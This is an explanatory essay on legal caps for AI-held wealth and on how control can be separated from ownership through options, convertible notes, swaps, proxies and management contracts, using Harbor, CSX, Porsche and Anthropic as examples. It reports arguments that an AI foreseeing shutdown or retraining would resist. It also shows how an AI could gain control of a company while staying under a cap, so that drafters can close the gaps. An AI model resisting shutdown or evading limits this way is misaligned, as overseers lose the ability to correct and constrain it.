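# Control without ownership and caps on AI-held wealth

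## Caps on what an AI may own, and how control can sit apart from title

A cap on AI-held wealth is a legal limit on what an artificial intelligence system may own. The limit can be a sum of money or zero. In the United States, an AI system is not currently a legal person, so it cannot own anything, and courts have had little reason to consider the matter. Several academics and writers want to let AI systems hold property, mostly because they think it would make the systems less dangerous. Legislators in a dozen states want to prohibit it permanently.

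A cap on what an AI may own needs a test for which assets belong to the AI. Checking whose name is on each asset would miss a good deal, because an AI with almost nothing in its own name could still run a company, choose what the company buys and sells, and take most of the profit. Accountants faced the same problem long ago with people and companies. Their rules on when one company must include another in its accounts (IFRS 10 in most of the world, ASC 810 in the United States) depend on control and not on ownership alone, so they are a natural place to look for a definition.

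### Title, decisions and proceeds

Ordinary ownership combines title, the right to decide and the right to the proceeds. Title is legal ownership as a court or register would record it. The right to decide covers using, selling or lending the property, or leaving it idle. The proceeds are whatever the property earns or sells for. Someone who owns a house outright has all three and seldom needs to separate them.

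A pension fund fully separates title, control and benefit. A trustee holds title to the investments, a hired manager decides what to buy and sell, and retired workers receive the money. None of them owns the investments the way a householder owns a house, and who counts as the owner depends on why one asks. A creditor of the trustee cares about title, while a tax office may care more about who receives the income. Someone worried about how the money will be used should look at the manager.

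Contracts separate control from title, and a few kinds are common. A share is a unit of ownership in a company that normally carries a vote and a claim on profits. An option is a right, but not an obligation, to buy or sell something at an agreed price within an agreed time. Convertible debt is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares on terms fixed in advance. A licence is an owner's permission to use something, such as a patent, without acquiring it. To account for the separation of control from title, a party that controls a company consolidates it, which means reporting the company's assets and debts together with its own.

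These contracts are all ordinary and require no concealment, but each can give its holder a lot of influence while adding little to the holder's listed assets. An option over most of a company's shares gives its holder no votes yet, but everyone who does vote knows that the holder could soon have them. A company with an exclusive licence for the whole life of a patent earns what an owner would earn without owning the patent. This is usually called de facto control, meaning the practical ability to direct an asset or a company without a majority of votes or legal title.

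### The case for letting an AI own property

The most developed argument for AI property rights rests on game theory. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI that can carry out long plans and whose goals differ somewhat from its makers'. Under current law, the company that made the AI also owns it, and will want to switch it off or retrain it as soon as a more obedient replacement is available. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, so humans, who can foresee the resistance, have reason to strike first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

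They argue that more ordinary laws would not help much, because an AI that already expects to be switched off has little more to fear from a fine. A promise to leave it running is hard to believe, since humans could withdraw it later if keeping it became expensive.

Suppose an AI can sell a cure for a disease in return for computing power, and a court will enforce the bargain. Both sides gain from the sale, and each can expect to gain more from a long run of such sales than from winning a conflict. To trade this way, the AI needs the right to make contracts, to keep what it receives and to sue those who damage it. Corporations, which are not human either, already have these rights.

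The obvious objection is that property brings power, and an AI allowed to accumulate it may become strong enough not to need the bargain. Salib and Goldstein respond with an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side could then expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. This incentive for peace disappears only for an AI so powerful that it could win with almost no losses or had nothing left to gain from trade. They concede that rights could raise the danger if a moderately powerful AI used its property to become that powerful.

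Their remedy is a set of duties for AIs that own property, with no limit on wealth. An AI might have to refrain from improving its own capabilities without human oversight, stay out of weapons and political influence, and disclose information to regulators. Penalties would depend on how far a breach had helped the AI become ungovernable, since the breach might cause no immediate harm. These duties have the same weakness as a cap, because a rule against an AI investing in weapons does little if a company that the AI manages can make the investment.

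In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. An AI with property would have a stake in property law as a whole, and if it helped seize what humans own, it would have to wonder whose property would be seized next. Guive adds that a company that had to pay its AI wages would have a strong commercial reason to train one that willingly handed money back to cover its costs. The argument does not assume that AI systems will want to buy human labour, as Guive thinks Salib and Goldstein's does. It also sets no cap on what an AI may own.

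A cap on AI-held wealth appears in online discussion of these ideas as a compromise. People who doubt the trade argument point out that a developer can copy an AI worker for little more than the cost of the computing it uses, so humans may soon have nothing to sell that an AI couldn't buy for less elsewhere. One suggestion is to give property rights to the first such systems, but not to an endless series of copies, and to limit the wealth that any one system can own. The suggestion includes neither an amount for the limit nor a method of counting.

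A cap on AI-held wealth also fits awkwardly with the game-theoretic argument it is supposed to rescue. That argument relies on expected gains from future trade to keep the peace, and an AI that has reached its cap can save nothing from the next trade. It can still earn and spend, because the cap limits wealth held, not income. But it also gains a motive to take payment in forms the cap does not count, so a cap that counts only title would encourage arrangements such as an option in place of shares, or a long contract to manage a business in place of owning it.

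Other people reject the rights themselves. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma representative behind one of the state bills, as saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". Alexander and Caviola (2026) oppose blanket bans in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, but they accept that a capable AI might use property, contracts and control of companies to gather wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. They suggest narrower prohibitions, such as keeping AI systems away from bank accounts or the stock market. They also note that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth with no legal status at all, which is as much a problem for a cap of zero as for any other cap.

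### Bills that set the cap at zero

Alexander and Caviola count bills in 12 states since 2022 and enacted laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. All four laws deny AI systems legal personhood, meaning the capacity to have rights and duties. Because ownership is a right, the laws in effect cap what an AI may own at zero. The newer bills also list specific things an AI may not do or be. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on all these bills, reports that many share nearly identical wording, so one is worth examining closely.

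Representative Thad Claggett introduced Ohio's House Bill 469 in September 2025. According to News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, the bill aims to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. Under section 1357.05 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, the law would not recognise an AI system as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property of any kind, including land, financial accounts, digital assets and intellectual property.

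The word "controlling" seems to extend the clause beyond title, but the bill doesn't define it. The bill does define "developer", "manufacturer", "owner", "person" and "emergent properties". *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the state's Legislative Service Commission, notes that this last term appears nowhere else in the bill.

So a court would have to choose between two readings. The clause could deny only legal standing, so that an AI may in fact direct an asset but nobody can assert in court its right to do so. Or it could prohibit the direction itself, so that someone is in breach whenever an AI directs an asset. The verb "recognized" favours the first reading, as does Strohacker's paraphrase of the clause as a bar on granting an AI the status of owner, controller or title holder. The second reading would also cover too much. The bill's definition of AI includes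 any software that simulates learning or problem solving and produces outputs from data or rules, and much ordinary trading and stock-control software does that while directing somebody's property.

The next subsection supports the same conclusion, because it assumes that AI systems will manage assets. It attributes everything "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for the system's development, deployment or operation. This is an attribution rule, a legal rule that counts one party's holdings as another's when applying a limit. Here, it counts assets as belonging to a human or a company rather than the AI. That suits a sponsor who wants a person to be responsible for every AI system. But it would defeat a $10m cap on AI-held wealth, because everything the AI managed would count as somebody else's and the AI's own total would always be zero.

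The attribution clause has two internal problems. Three different companies may develop, deploy and operate an AI, and the bill does not rank them. Also, if an AI manages a business that belongs to an outsider, the clause, read literally, assigns the outsider's assets to whoever runs the AI, which is presumably unintended.

Section 1357.04 voids any appointment of an AI as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" within a company. It is debatable whether those words cover a contract that hires an AI from outside to run the business. According to Alexander and Caviola, existing laws do not address whether a non-person can run a corporation, a gap that bears on Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies.

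House Bill 469 has not moved for a year. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings in the Technology and Innovation Committee, on 21 October, 4 November and 13 November 2025, and none since. The Alliance for Secure AI testified in favour of the bill, and TechNet, an industry group, testified against it. Ford's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (12 November 2026) reported that eight AI bills were pending in that committee and that major AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the end of the year. Ohio's legislature works in two-year terms. *Ohio's 2024 Lame Duck Session* (2025), by the law firm Benesch, explains that when the last term closed in December 2024, any bill not on its way to the governor effectively died. House Bill 469 faces the same outcome when the current term ends.

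Missouri's version got a little further. Representatives Miller and Amato each sponsored a bill, and a committee merged the two (House Bills 1746 and 1769). The summary in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* has an almost identical property clause, under which no AI may be an "owner, controller, or holder of title" and associated assets go to a responsible human or organisation. The summary doesn't define "controller" either. Nobody spoke against the merged bill at the hearing, and the committee approved it by 10 votes to 0. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) is a favourable report on 30 March 2026, by 9 votes to 0.

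Both bills died when the session ended, according to the tracking site Ungovr. It attributes the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills to the Trump administration's demand that states defer to federal regulation, and to fear of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money. An earlier version had died in May 2025, according to BillTrack50. Neither state has enacted its property clause, and the clause's wording does not seem to have been the obstacle in either case.

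These bills and laws all set the cap at zero. No state appears to have enacted or proposed a higher cap, and the published arguments for AI property rights do not include one.

### The Harbor case

We can test each definition of control with an invented example. Suppose a law lets an AI own property and make contracts but caps its assets at $10m. One AI owns $1m in cash and a $7m note (a written promise of repayment) from a company called Harbor. The AI may convert the note into 80% of Harbor's shares at any time.

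Harbor has $50m of assets. A bank loan funds $42m of them, the AI's note funds $7m, and the remaining $1m is equity from one human owner, who currently holds all the shares. The AI runs Harbor under a ten-year contract and receives 60% of the profit.

| Asset | Title | Decisions | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m cash | The AI | The AI | The AI |
| $7m convertible note | The AI | The AI, which may convert at any time | The AI: repayment, or 80% of the shares |
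| All of Harbor's present shares | The human owner | The human owner, who has every vote | The human owner: the profit left after the AI's 60% |
| Harbor's $50m of assets | Harbor | The AI, under the ten-year contract | Harbor's lenders first, then the AI and the human owner |

An official who counts only the assets the AI has title to finds $8m, which is under the $10m cap, and misses another $50m that the AI directs but does not own.

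Converting the note would not fix this. It would cancel the note, leaving Harbor with $42m of debt and $8m of equity. The AI's 80% stake would have a book value of $6.4m, bringing its total wealth, including cash, to $7.4m. By this measure, its wealth would fall by $600,000 on the day it gained a large majority of the votes, because most of Harbor's money is borrowed and the shares are worth little compared with the assets they give control over. A drafter therefore has to define control and also choose whether to count wealth gross or net of debt.

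Under a cap of zero on the Ohio model, the AI could hold neither the cash nor the note, so a person or a company would have to hold them in its place. Somebody would also have to sign the management contract for the AI. The AI could then still choose what Harbor buys and sells, unless a court treated the contract as a void appointment. The attribution clause, read literally, would count Harbor's $50m as the property of whoever deployed the AI.

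The case is hard because its parts are ordinary. With only the contract, the AI would be a hired manager on generous terms, and with only the note, it would be a lender with a right to convert, which many lenders have. Few people would call a human in either position the owner of Harbor. If the AI has nevertheless exceeded its cap, the law has to identify which of these rights, or which combination, put it over the cap.

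## Rights over votes: options, convertible debt and voting agreements

Harbor's human owner has every vote in the company, but the AI can take 80% of the voting power by converting its note. This matters because shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the managers. A share register lists who can vote today. To find out who can control the votes, an examiner also has to look for rights to acquire shares, agreements about how other people vote theirs, and promises by the company to get someone's consent before it acts.

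### Options and convertible debt

An option lets its holder buy shares at a set price, the exercise price, during a set time, the exercise period. If the exercise price is $10 and the shares sell for $15, the holder gains $5 a share by exercising. If they sell for $4, nobody would exercise except to get the votes. A holder of convertible debt exchanges the debt for shares. The conversion ratio is the number of shares the holder gets for a given amount of debt, and the conversion price is that amount divided by the number of shares.

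Suppose Harbor has 1 million shares. For the AI to end up with 80%, its note must convert into 4 million new shares, because 4 million is 80% of the resulting 5 million. The conversion price is therefore $7m divided by 4 million, or $1.75 a share. In general, someone who receives *c* new shares in a company that already has *n* gets *c*/(*n* + *c*) of the total.

That fraction could shrink if Harbor first sold shares to somebody else. After a sale of 5 million, 4 million new shares would give the AI only 40% of the company. Harbor's note avoids this by promising a percentage of the company instead of a fixed number of shares, so the AI could claim more shares if Harbor sold any to others. An examiner should check whether a note promises a percentage or a number.

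An unexercised option gives its holder influence because others know it can be exercised. If Harbor's owner wants to dismiss the AI as manager, the AI can convert first and outvote the owner. The owner knows this, as does any director who wants to keep a seat after a conversion, so they may give the AI what it wants even if it never converts. The company's records would then show a single human shareholder voting freely on everything.

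The holder's influence depends on the terms. Converting would cost Harbor's AI $600,000 in book value and its right to be repaid before the shareholders if Harbor failed. That is cheap for control of $50m of assets, but an AI on good terms with the owner has no reason to convert.

Timing matters at least as much as price. Suppose the note required 90 days' notice of conversion, while the owner could call a shareholders' meeting within ten days. The owner could appoint new directors, who could end the AI's contract and sell Harbor's best assets before the AI had any votes. Under IFRS 10, similar facts help determine whether to count potential voting rights, which are votes a party could obtain by exercising an option or converting a debt.

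It is reasonable to object to counting these rights at all. Lenders often take conversion rights to share in a company's success, with no wish to run it, and many never convert. Counting every such right also assigns the same votes twice, to the people who have them now and to those who might acquire them.

### The 60-day rule

For disclosure purposes, US securities law treats some rights to acquire shares as ownership of those shares. Anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose it. Rule 13d-3 defines a beneficial owner as someone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, whoever has title. The current text in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, extends this to shares that a person has the right to acquire within 60 days, including through options, warrants (options issued by the company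 itself) or convertible debt.

The rule also treats someone as the beneficial owner if they use a trust, proxy or similar device as part of a scheme to avoid reporting.

The rule counts shares a person could acquire as if they already existed, but only when calculating that person's percentage stake. Under this rule, the AI would own 80% of Harbor and the human owner 100%. The total of 180% is harmless in a disclosure rule, since investors want to know both figures. It would also be harmless in a cap that applied only to AIs, because nobody would need to add the two stakes together.

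The rule would miss a lot if a drafter copied it into a cap unchanged:

- A right that the holder can't use for 61 days normally counts for nothing. There is an exception for anyone who acquired the right with the purpose or effect of influencing control of the company, and a drafter should keep it. Otherwise a 90-day notice period in Harbor's note would reduce the AI's stake from 80% to zero.
- The rule covers voting shares in listed companies. Harbor is private.
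- Management contracts give no right to acquire shares, so they fall outside the 60-day test.
- The consequence of crossing 5% is a duty to file a form. The holder may keep the shares and vote them.

Contracts that pay out in cash are a harder problem, and courts and regulators have argued about them for nearly 20 years.

### Gains without shares

In a cash-settled total return swap, one party receives the gains on a block of shares without owning them. According to Proskauer's *Second Circuit Sidesteps Whether Equity Swaps Confer Beneficial Ownership* (2011), the short party, usually a bank, pays the long party according to how the shares perform, and the long party pays interest on an agreed sum. In a swap on 1 million shares at $50, the bank pays the long party $10m if the price rises to $60, and the long party pays the bank $5m if the price falls to $45.

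The bank doesn't want to bet on the share price, so it usually hedges by buying 1 million shares, which gives it their votes. The contract may give the fund no say in how the bank uses those votes, but the bank would like to keep the fund as a client. When the swap ends, the bank no longer needs the shares, and the fund is an obvious buyer.

In *The New Vote Buying*, Hu and Black (2006) explain that corporate law generally makes votes proportional to economic ownership because people who gain from good decisions have a reason to vote well. Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, let investors separate the two cheaply. Hu and Black introduced the term "empty voting" for having more votes than economic interest. In an extreme case, the voter profits when the share price falls. Their term "hidden (morphable) ownership" describes an economic interest that comes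 with no visible votes but can quickly acquire them, as when a fund ends a swap and buys the shares the bank held to hedge it.

A new swap is worth about zero because neither side has yet gained or lost anything, so it would add almost nothing to the total under a cap that counts assets at their market value. Harbor's AI could post its $1m of cash as security for a swap on several million dollars' worth of shares, and its listed assets would not change.

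The leading American case on whether the long party in a swap owns the shares concerned the railway company CSX. In 2008, two investment funds, The Children's Investment Fund (TCI) and 3G Capital, used swaps on CSX shares while campaigning to put their own candidates on its board. CSX sued, arguing that the funds should have disclosed their position earlier.

Mondaq reported that Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled on 11 June 2008 that the swaps could count as beneficial ownership. He relied on the anti-evasion clause and did not decide whether a swap would be enough without a scheme to evade the disclosure rules. He ordered the funds not to break those rules again, but refused to stop them from voting. The funds later won board seats, according to McDermott's *Second Circuit Issues Opinion in CSX v. TCI* (2011).

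The appeal took another three years. The Second Circuit (2011), the federal appeals court in New York, had already upheld the refusal to bar the funds from voting. In July 2011 it cancelled the order against future violations and sent the case back to Kaplan to determine whether the funds had acted as a group in buying or selling CSX shares. The judges disagreed about swaps and left that issue open. Judge Winter wrote separately that a cash-settled swap does not make the long party a beneficial owner unless the parties also have some understanding about the votes or the shares. Schulte Roth & Zabel (2011), the firm that had represented TCI, conceded that Kaplan's ruling on the swaps still stood on the facts of that case.

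According to Morgan Lewis, the court confirmed that a judge can't take away a shareholder's votes for late disclosure once the shareholder has corrected the record in time. This rule makes sense for a law meant to inform other investors. Disclosure wouldn't bring an AI back under a wealth cap, so the drafter of a cap has to provide another remedy, such as a forced sale.

In 2022 the SEC, the US securities regulator, proposed treating holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners. After objections, the SEC (2023) dropped the idea and issued guidance on the existing rule. According to National Law Review, the holder of a cash-settled derivative may count as an owner only if the contract gives voting or investment power over the shares, the holder is using it to evade reporting, or it includes a right to acquire the shares within 60 days or for the purpose of control. An ordinary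 swap with a bank that makes no promises meets none of these conditions.

### Porsche's options on Volkswagen

Porsche's attempt to take over Volkswagen is the best-known example of using cash-settled contracts to pursue control of a company. On 16 September 2008, Porsche raised its stake to 35.14% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares. In *Porsche concludes mandatory offer* (2008), Porsche SE said this gave it de facto control, even though others held nearly two-thirds of the votes. A minority stake can give control when many small shareholders don't vote.

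On 26 October, Porsche SE's *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008) reported a much bigger position of 42.6% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5%, for a total of 74.1%. The options would pay Porsche the difference between Volkswagen's share price and an agreed price, but they carried no votes and no right to receive shares. A domination agreement is a contract under German law that lets a parent company give binding instructions to a subsidiary's management. Shareholders with three-quarters of the votes cast normally have to approve it.

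The German state of Lower Saxony held about 20% of Volkswagen. If the banks that had sold Porsche its options were holding matching shares as a hedge, only about 6% remained for everyone else. Short sellers, who had borrowed Volkswagen shares and sold them hoping to buy them back for less, had to compete for what was left. According to Porsche SE's *Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares* (2008), the share price at one point passed €1,000. To calm the market, Porsche offered to settle options on up to 5% of the shares.

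The options may not have given Porsche any more control than its shares did. A month later, DW reported that Porsche's chief executive, Wendelin Wiedeking, had given up on reaching a majority that year because the shares cost too much. Porsche still wanted 50% and hoped for 75%. It never reached 75%, and in 2009 it agreed to transfer options on about 17% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares to Qatar Holding, according to SWF Institute's *Porsche Automobil Holding SE*.

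The options still helped Porsche pursue control. Buying a third of a company pushes up its price, and the options compensated Porsche for the increase. *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options* reports a gain of €6.83bn in the 2007/08 business year and nearly the same again in the following six months. Porsche called the options a hedge on shares it meant to buy, while some commentators thought the strategy was partly speculation. The options also encouraged banks to hold shares that a rival bidder could otherwise have bought.

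An examiner should therefore list cash-settled contracts separately from votes and from rights to acquire votes. A combined total, such as the 74.1% figure, overstates what the holder can do at the next shareholders' meeting. The contracts still need to be listed because they indicate where a large block of shares is likely to go.

### Proxies, voting trusts and vetoes

A party can also get votes without acquiring shares or any financial exposure to them. A proxy is authority to vote someone else's shares. Shareholders of large companies routinely grant proxies before annual meetings and can usually withdraw them. An irrevocable proxy is much closer to a transfer of the vote. At Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, two irrevocable proxies give the chief executive the votes of two charities that own shares, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest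 on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The charities keep ownership of the shares and any dividends.

In a voting trust, shareholders transfer title to a trustee, who votes the shares while the original holders keep the economic benefit. A title search finds the trustee, who may be following someone else's instructions, so an examiner needs to read the trust deed. Shareholders can also agree to vote a certain way, often for each other's board candidates.

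An AI that isn't a legal person probably couldn't be a proxy holder or a trustee. But a human could hold the proxy and always vote as the AI recommends, with or without promising to. A promise would at least leave a document, but without one, the only way to detect the arrangement would be to compare the AI's recommendations with the votes.

Pre-approval covenants bind the company rather than its shareholders. The company promises not to take certain actions, such as borrowing, issuing shares or replacing its chief executive, without the consent of a named party. Lenders have long relied on narrow promises of this kind, which accountants call protective rights because they guard a party's interest without letting it direct the business. A long enough list of vetoes does let the party help direct the business. If it can reject every budget and every candidate for chief executive, the directors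 need its consent to choose either, although it can't make those choices alone.

A Delaware lawsuit tested how far such approval rights can extend. In 2014, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that gave him approval rights over most company decisions, according to Mondaq. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, held the main provisions void. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts the board in charge of a company's business, and the court found that the agreement had taken that role from the board.

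Many companies had similar agreements, and within months Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) to the state's corporation law. The section lets a company contract with current or prospective shareholders to restrict its own actions or to seek someone's approval before it acts. The contract must not include terms that would be unlawful in the company's charter, and the company must receive something in return. The amendment did not cover lawsuits already pending, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

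On 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 decision because the fund had sued too late. A void act can be challenged at any time, but a provision is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same thing (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026). Moelis & Company could have given its founder these rights in another lawful way, so the provisions were at most voidable, which meant the fund had about three years from 2014 to sue. The court also cancelled a $6m award of lawyers' fees, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*.

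Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the provisions were valid or address the substance of the amendment to section 122. Cooley (2026) expects the ruling to make such challenges harder to bring in practice. For agreements signed since the amendment, section 122(18) matters more than the ruling.

If Harbor were a Delaware corporation and the AI could make contracts, the AI's right to convert would arguably make it a "prospective shareholder". Harbor could then promise not to appoint a chief executive, sell a building or borrow money without the AI's consent. The AI would still hold $8m in assets and no votes. An examiner can no longer assume that a Delaware court would strike down such a promise as an intrusion on the board.

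### Amazon's notes in Anthropic

Amazon's investment in Anthropic combines most of these arrangements in one company, with public documents. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. It has several kinds of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

| Class | Held by | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Full |
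| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, but a share generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer | Same as Class A |
| F | A company organised by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by trustees with no financial stake | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

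Amazon began lending to Anthropic in 2023. Amazon (2026) reported in its first-quarter accounts that it had invested $8.0bn in convertible notes by the end of 2025 and had since converted some of them into nonvoting preferred stock. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

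*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes the remaining terms from the final prospectus. Notes with $6.2bn of principal could convert into 1.84 billion Class N shares, at an average of about $3.37. Amazon converted some of them into 293 million shares when Anthropic went public. The rest became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if a limit on Amazon's ownership allows it. Anthropic repays any unconverted notes in cash when they fall due. The conversion price of the rollover notes is the lowest of $3.37, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price, so Amazon would be entitled to more shares if Anthropic's share price collapsed. If notes on those terms converted into voting shares, the lender's potential votes would increase as the company weakened.

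*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the limit is 12% of Anthropic and that Amazon could have waived it but chose not to. Yet Amazon now holds 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of those outstanding. The contract presumably measures the 12% against a larger total. Cape Fear Advisors' widest count, which includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, is 18.1 billion, and Amazon holds 10.7% of that. Any percentage cap therefore has to specify which shares are included in the total. A limit that the investor can waive also shouldn't reduce the holding an examiner counts. Without the limit, Amazon would have 23.6%. Google also has a contractual limit, which is 15% according to Fortune (2026), and it holds 13.4%.

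Even with a 23.6% stake, Amazon would have no ordinary votes. Rule 13d-3 concerns voting shares, so Amazon's Class N stock would not count as a reportable stake under it. But Amazon can sell the stock to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gets voting Class A shares, so Amazon has some choice over who votes.

The founders' Class F share is nearly the reverse of Amazon's position. It has just over half the votes on general matters and no economic rights. An AI that owned a share like that would have enormous influence over a company worth more than $1 trillion, yet an official applying a $10m cap by market value might record the share's value as zero. The trust elects most of the board, despite the founders' majority on general matters, so an examiner has to list votes by subject rather than use one percentage to describe control of Anthropic.

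Amazon does not consolidate Anthropic in its accounts. It carries the notes at their estimated market value, $42.2bn at the end of March 2026, and keeps unrealised gains out of profit. Amazon treats its investment as a variable interest, roughly a stake whose value depends on how the company does, but says it is "not the primary beneficiary", the party that US rules require to consolidate. Amazon had also agreed to provide up to $20bn more to Anthropic as it delivered computing capacity.

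Valuing the notes is no easier than classifying them. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that, before the offering, Amazon valued its claim to 1.84 billion shares at $146.2bn, while Anthropic valued the same claim at $130.5bn. At $83 a share, the claim was worth $152.8bn. An examiner who counted only the notes' principal would have recorded $6.2bn.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined in 2024 whether Amazon had "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under UK merger law. Amazon's rights included consultation, advice to Anthropic on key business issues, and first notice of any change of control (UKTN, 2024). The CMA's view is that consultation and advice rights can in principle contribute to material influence, as can an agreement that makes a developer dependent on its partner (Competition Intelligence, 2024).

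The CMA never decided whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. According to its *Summary of phase 1 decision*, the merger rules didn't apply because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70m and the two companies together did not supply 25% of any product or service. It is therefore a mistake to cite the case as a finding that Amazon lacked influence.

### What an examiner should ask for

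Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, and Rijo's inventory of them is a good starting point for examining any company. The inventory lists the charter and bylaws, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, five financing agreements, the two charity proxies, and the agreements behind the trust and the founders' company. Anthropic was allowed to black out several conversion prices, so public filings may lack the number an examiner most needs. The law that creates the cap should include a power to demand complete copies.

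| Document | What to find in it |
|---|---|
| Charter, bylaws and share register | Who has title to each class, and what each class can vote on |
| Options, warrants and convertible notes, with all amendments | Exercise price, exercise period and conversion ratio; conditions and notice periods; who can waive a limit or transfer the right |
| Shareholders' and investors' rights agreements | Board seats, vetoes and promises about voting |
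| Proxies and voting trust deeds | Whether the shareholder can withdraw the authority, and who instructs the person voting |
| Internal agreements of any company or trust that holds a controlling share | Who decides how that share votes |
| Swap and cash-settled option contracts, from the holder and its banks | The shares involved, any hedge, any understanding about votes, and what happens when the contract ends |
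| Loan agreements and side letters | Consent, consultation and notice rights |
| Minutes and voting records | Whether people with formal votes have ever opposed the party under examination |

From these, the examiner should calculate each party's votes today, then recalculate them as if the party under examination exercised every right it can. The second figure should include the date the party could first hold those votes. Harbor's AI has 0% of the votes today and could have 80% the same day by converting. With a 90-day notice period, it would have 0% for the next three months and could have 80% after that, which would give the human owner three months to act.

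Under a cap of zero, the paperwork would show a human lender with an ordinary right to convert the debt into shares. To see whether the AI or the lender decides when to convert, the examiner would need the instructions given to the AI and the records of its output.

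## Running a business for its owner: management contracts and loan terms

Harbor's AI has no votes today, but it has a ten-year contract to run the company. Hiring an outsider doesn't always give the outsider control. A company that handles a small firm's payroll clearly doesn't control the firm, but a hotel chain that runs a whole hotel for its owner might, depending on what the contract lets it do. Loans raise a similar question, because a lender can attach so many conditions that the borrower has few decisions left.

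### Terms that give a manager control

A payroll company carries out decisions its client has already made, while a manager with authority over the budget, hiring and prices makes the decisions that determine how much the business earns. Many contracts require the owner to approve the budget each year, and an examiner should check what happens if the owner refuses. If last year's budget continues with an increase for inflation, refusing does very little to constrain the manager.

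How the owner can remove the manager matters just as much. An owner who can end the contract on 30 days' notice, for any reason, can usually win an argument by threatening to do so. Other contracts allow removal only for cause, such as fraud or a serious breach. The owner then has to prove the cause, perhaps in court, and can't remove a manager just for making decisions the owner dislikes. A ten-year contract that the owner can end next month gives the manager less security than a three-year contract that the owner can't end early. A large termination payment can also make a right to dismiss the manager useless in practice.

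A flat fee leaves the profit with the owner, while a share of profit puts the manager in something like an owner's position. A fee can also take most of the profit without mentioning profit. Suppose a business takes in $10m and spends $8m on staff, rent and supplies. A management fee of 18% of revenue sounds modest, but it comes to $1.8m, or 90% of the $2m that remains. An examiner should therefore convert every fee into a share of profit, whatever formula the contract uses. (US accounting rules have a separate test for whether a manager's fee counts as a stake in the business.)

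The most powerful term a manager can have is the right to choose the next owner. An unhappy owner can normally sell the business to someone more willing to stand up to the manager. But if the manager decides who gets the shares, it can replace the owner with someone it picks, who then holds all the owner's formal powers, including the power to dismiss the manager. Such rights are a familiar part of contracts in American medicine.

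### Doctor-owned practices

Most US states restrict the "corporate practice of medicine" to keep business owners out of medical decisions. Oregon's restriction dates from 1947, when its supreme court barred corporations from owning medical practices or employing physicians, according to National Law Review. Physicians must hold the majority interest in any corporation formed to practise medicine in the state, except hospitals and some rural clinics, according to an Oregon Legislature staff summary.

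Investors who want the income from a practice therefore use two companies. A doctor owns a professional corporation (PC), which employs the medical staff and treats the patients. The investors own a management services organisation (MSO), which handles payroll, hiring, billing and other business matters for a fee. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Oregon Enacts SB 951 Targeting MSO Influence and Healthcare Practitioner Noncompetes* describes a series of agreements that keep the two companies aligned while leaving clinical decisions to the practice. The doctor typically has a relationship with the MSO, and lawyers call the arrangement a "friendly PC".

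The doctor also signs an agreement not to sell the shares without the MSO's consent. In its strongest form, the agreement lets the MSO name another doctor to take over the shares at any time, sometimes for a token price. The practice still complies with the ownership rule because the replacement has a medical licence and the MSO never owns any shares.

Under US accounting rules, a party can control a business without a majority stake. Deloitte's *Appendix E — Industry-Specific Guidance* reproduces the general principle in ASC 810 that such control may exist "by contract, lease, agreement with other stockholders, or by court decree". An MSO that meets the test includes the practice in its consolidated accounts, even though a doctor holds all the shares and the practice would count as doctor-owned for licensing.

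A cap of zero has nearly the same problem. The law reserves title for one kind of owner, and everyone else uses contracts to control the decisions and collect the money. Broadcasters have made similar operating agreements with stations that ownership limits stopped them from buying. Medicine is a useful example for drafters because two states tried different ways to close the gap in 2025.

### Oregon's list of forbidden powers

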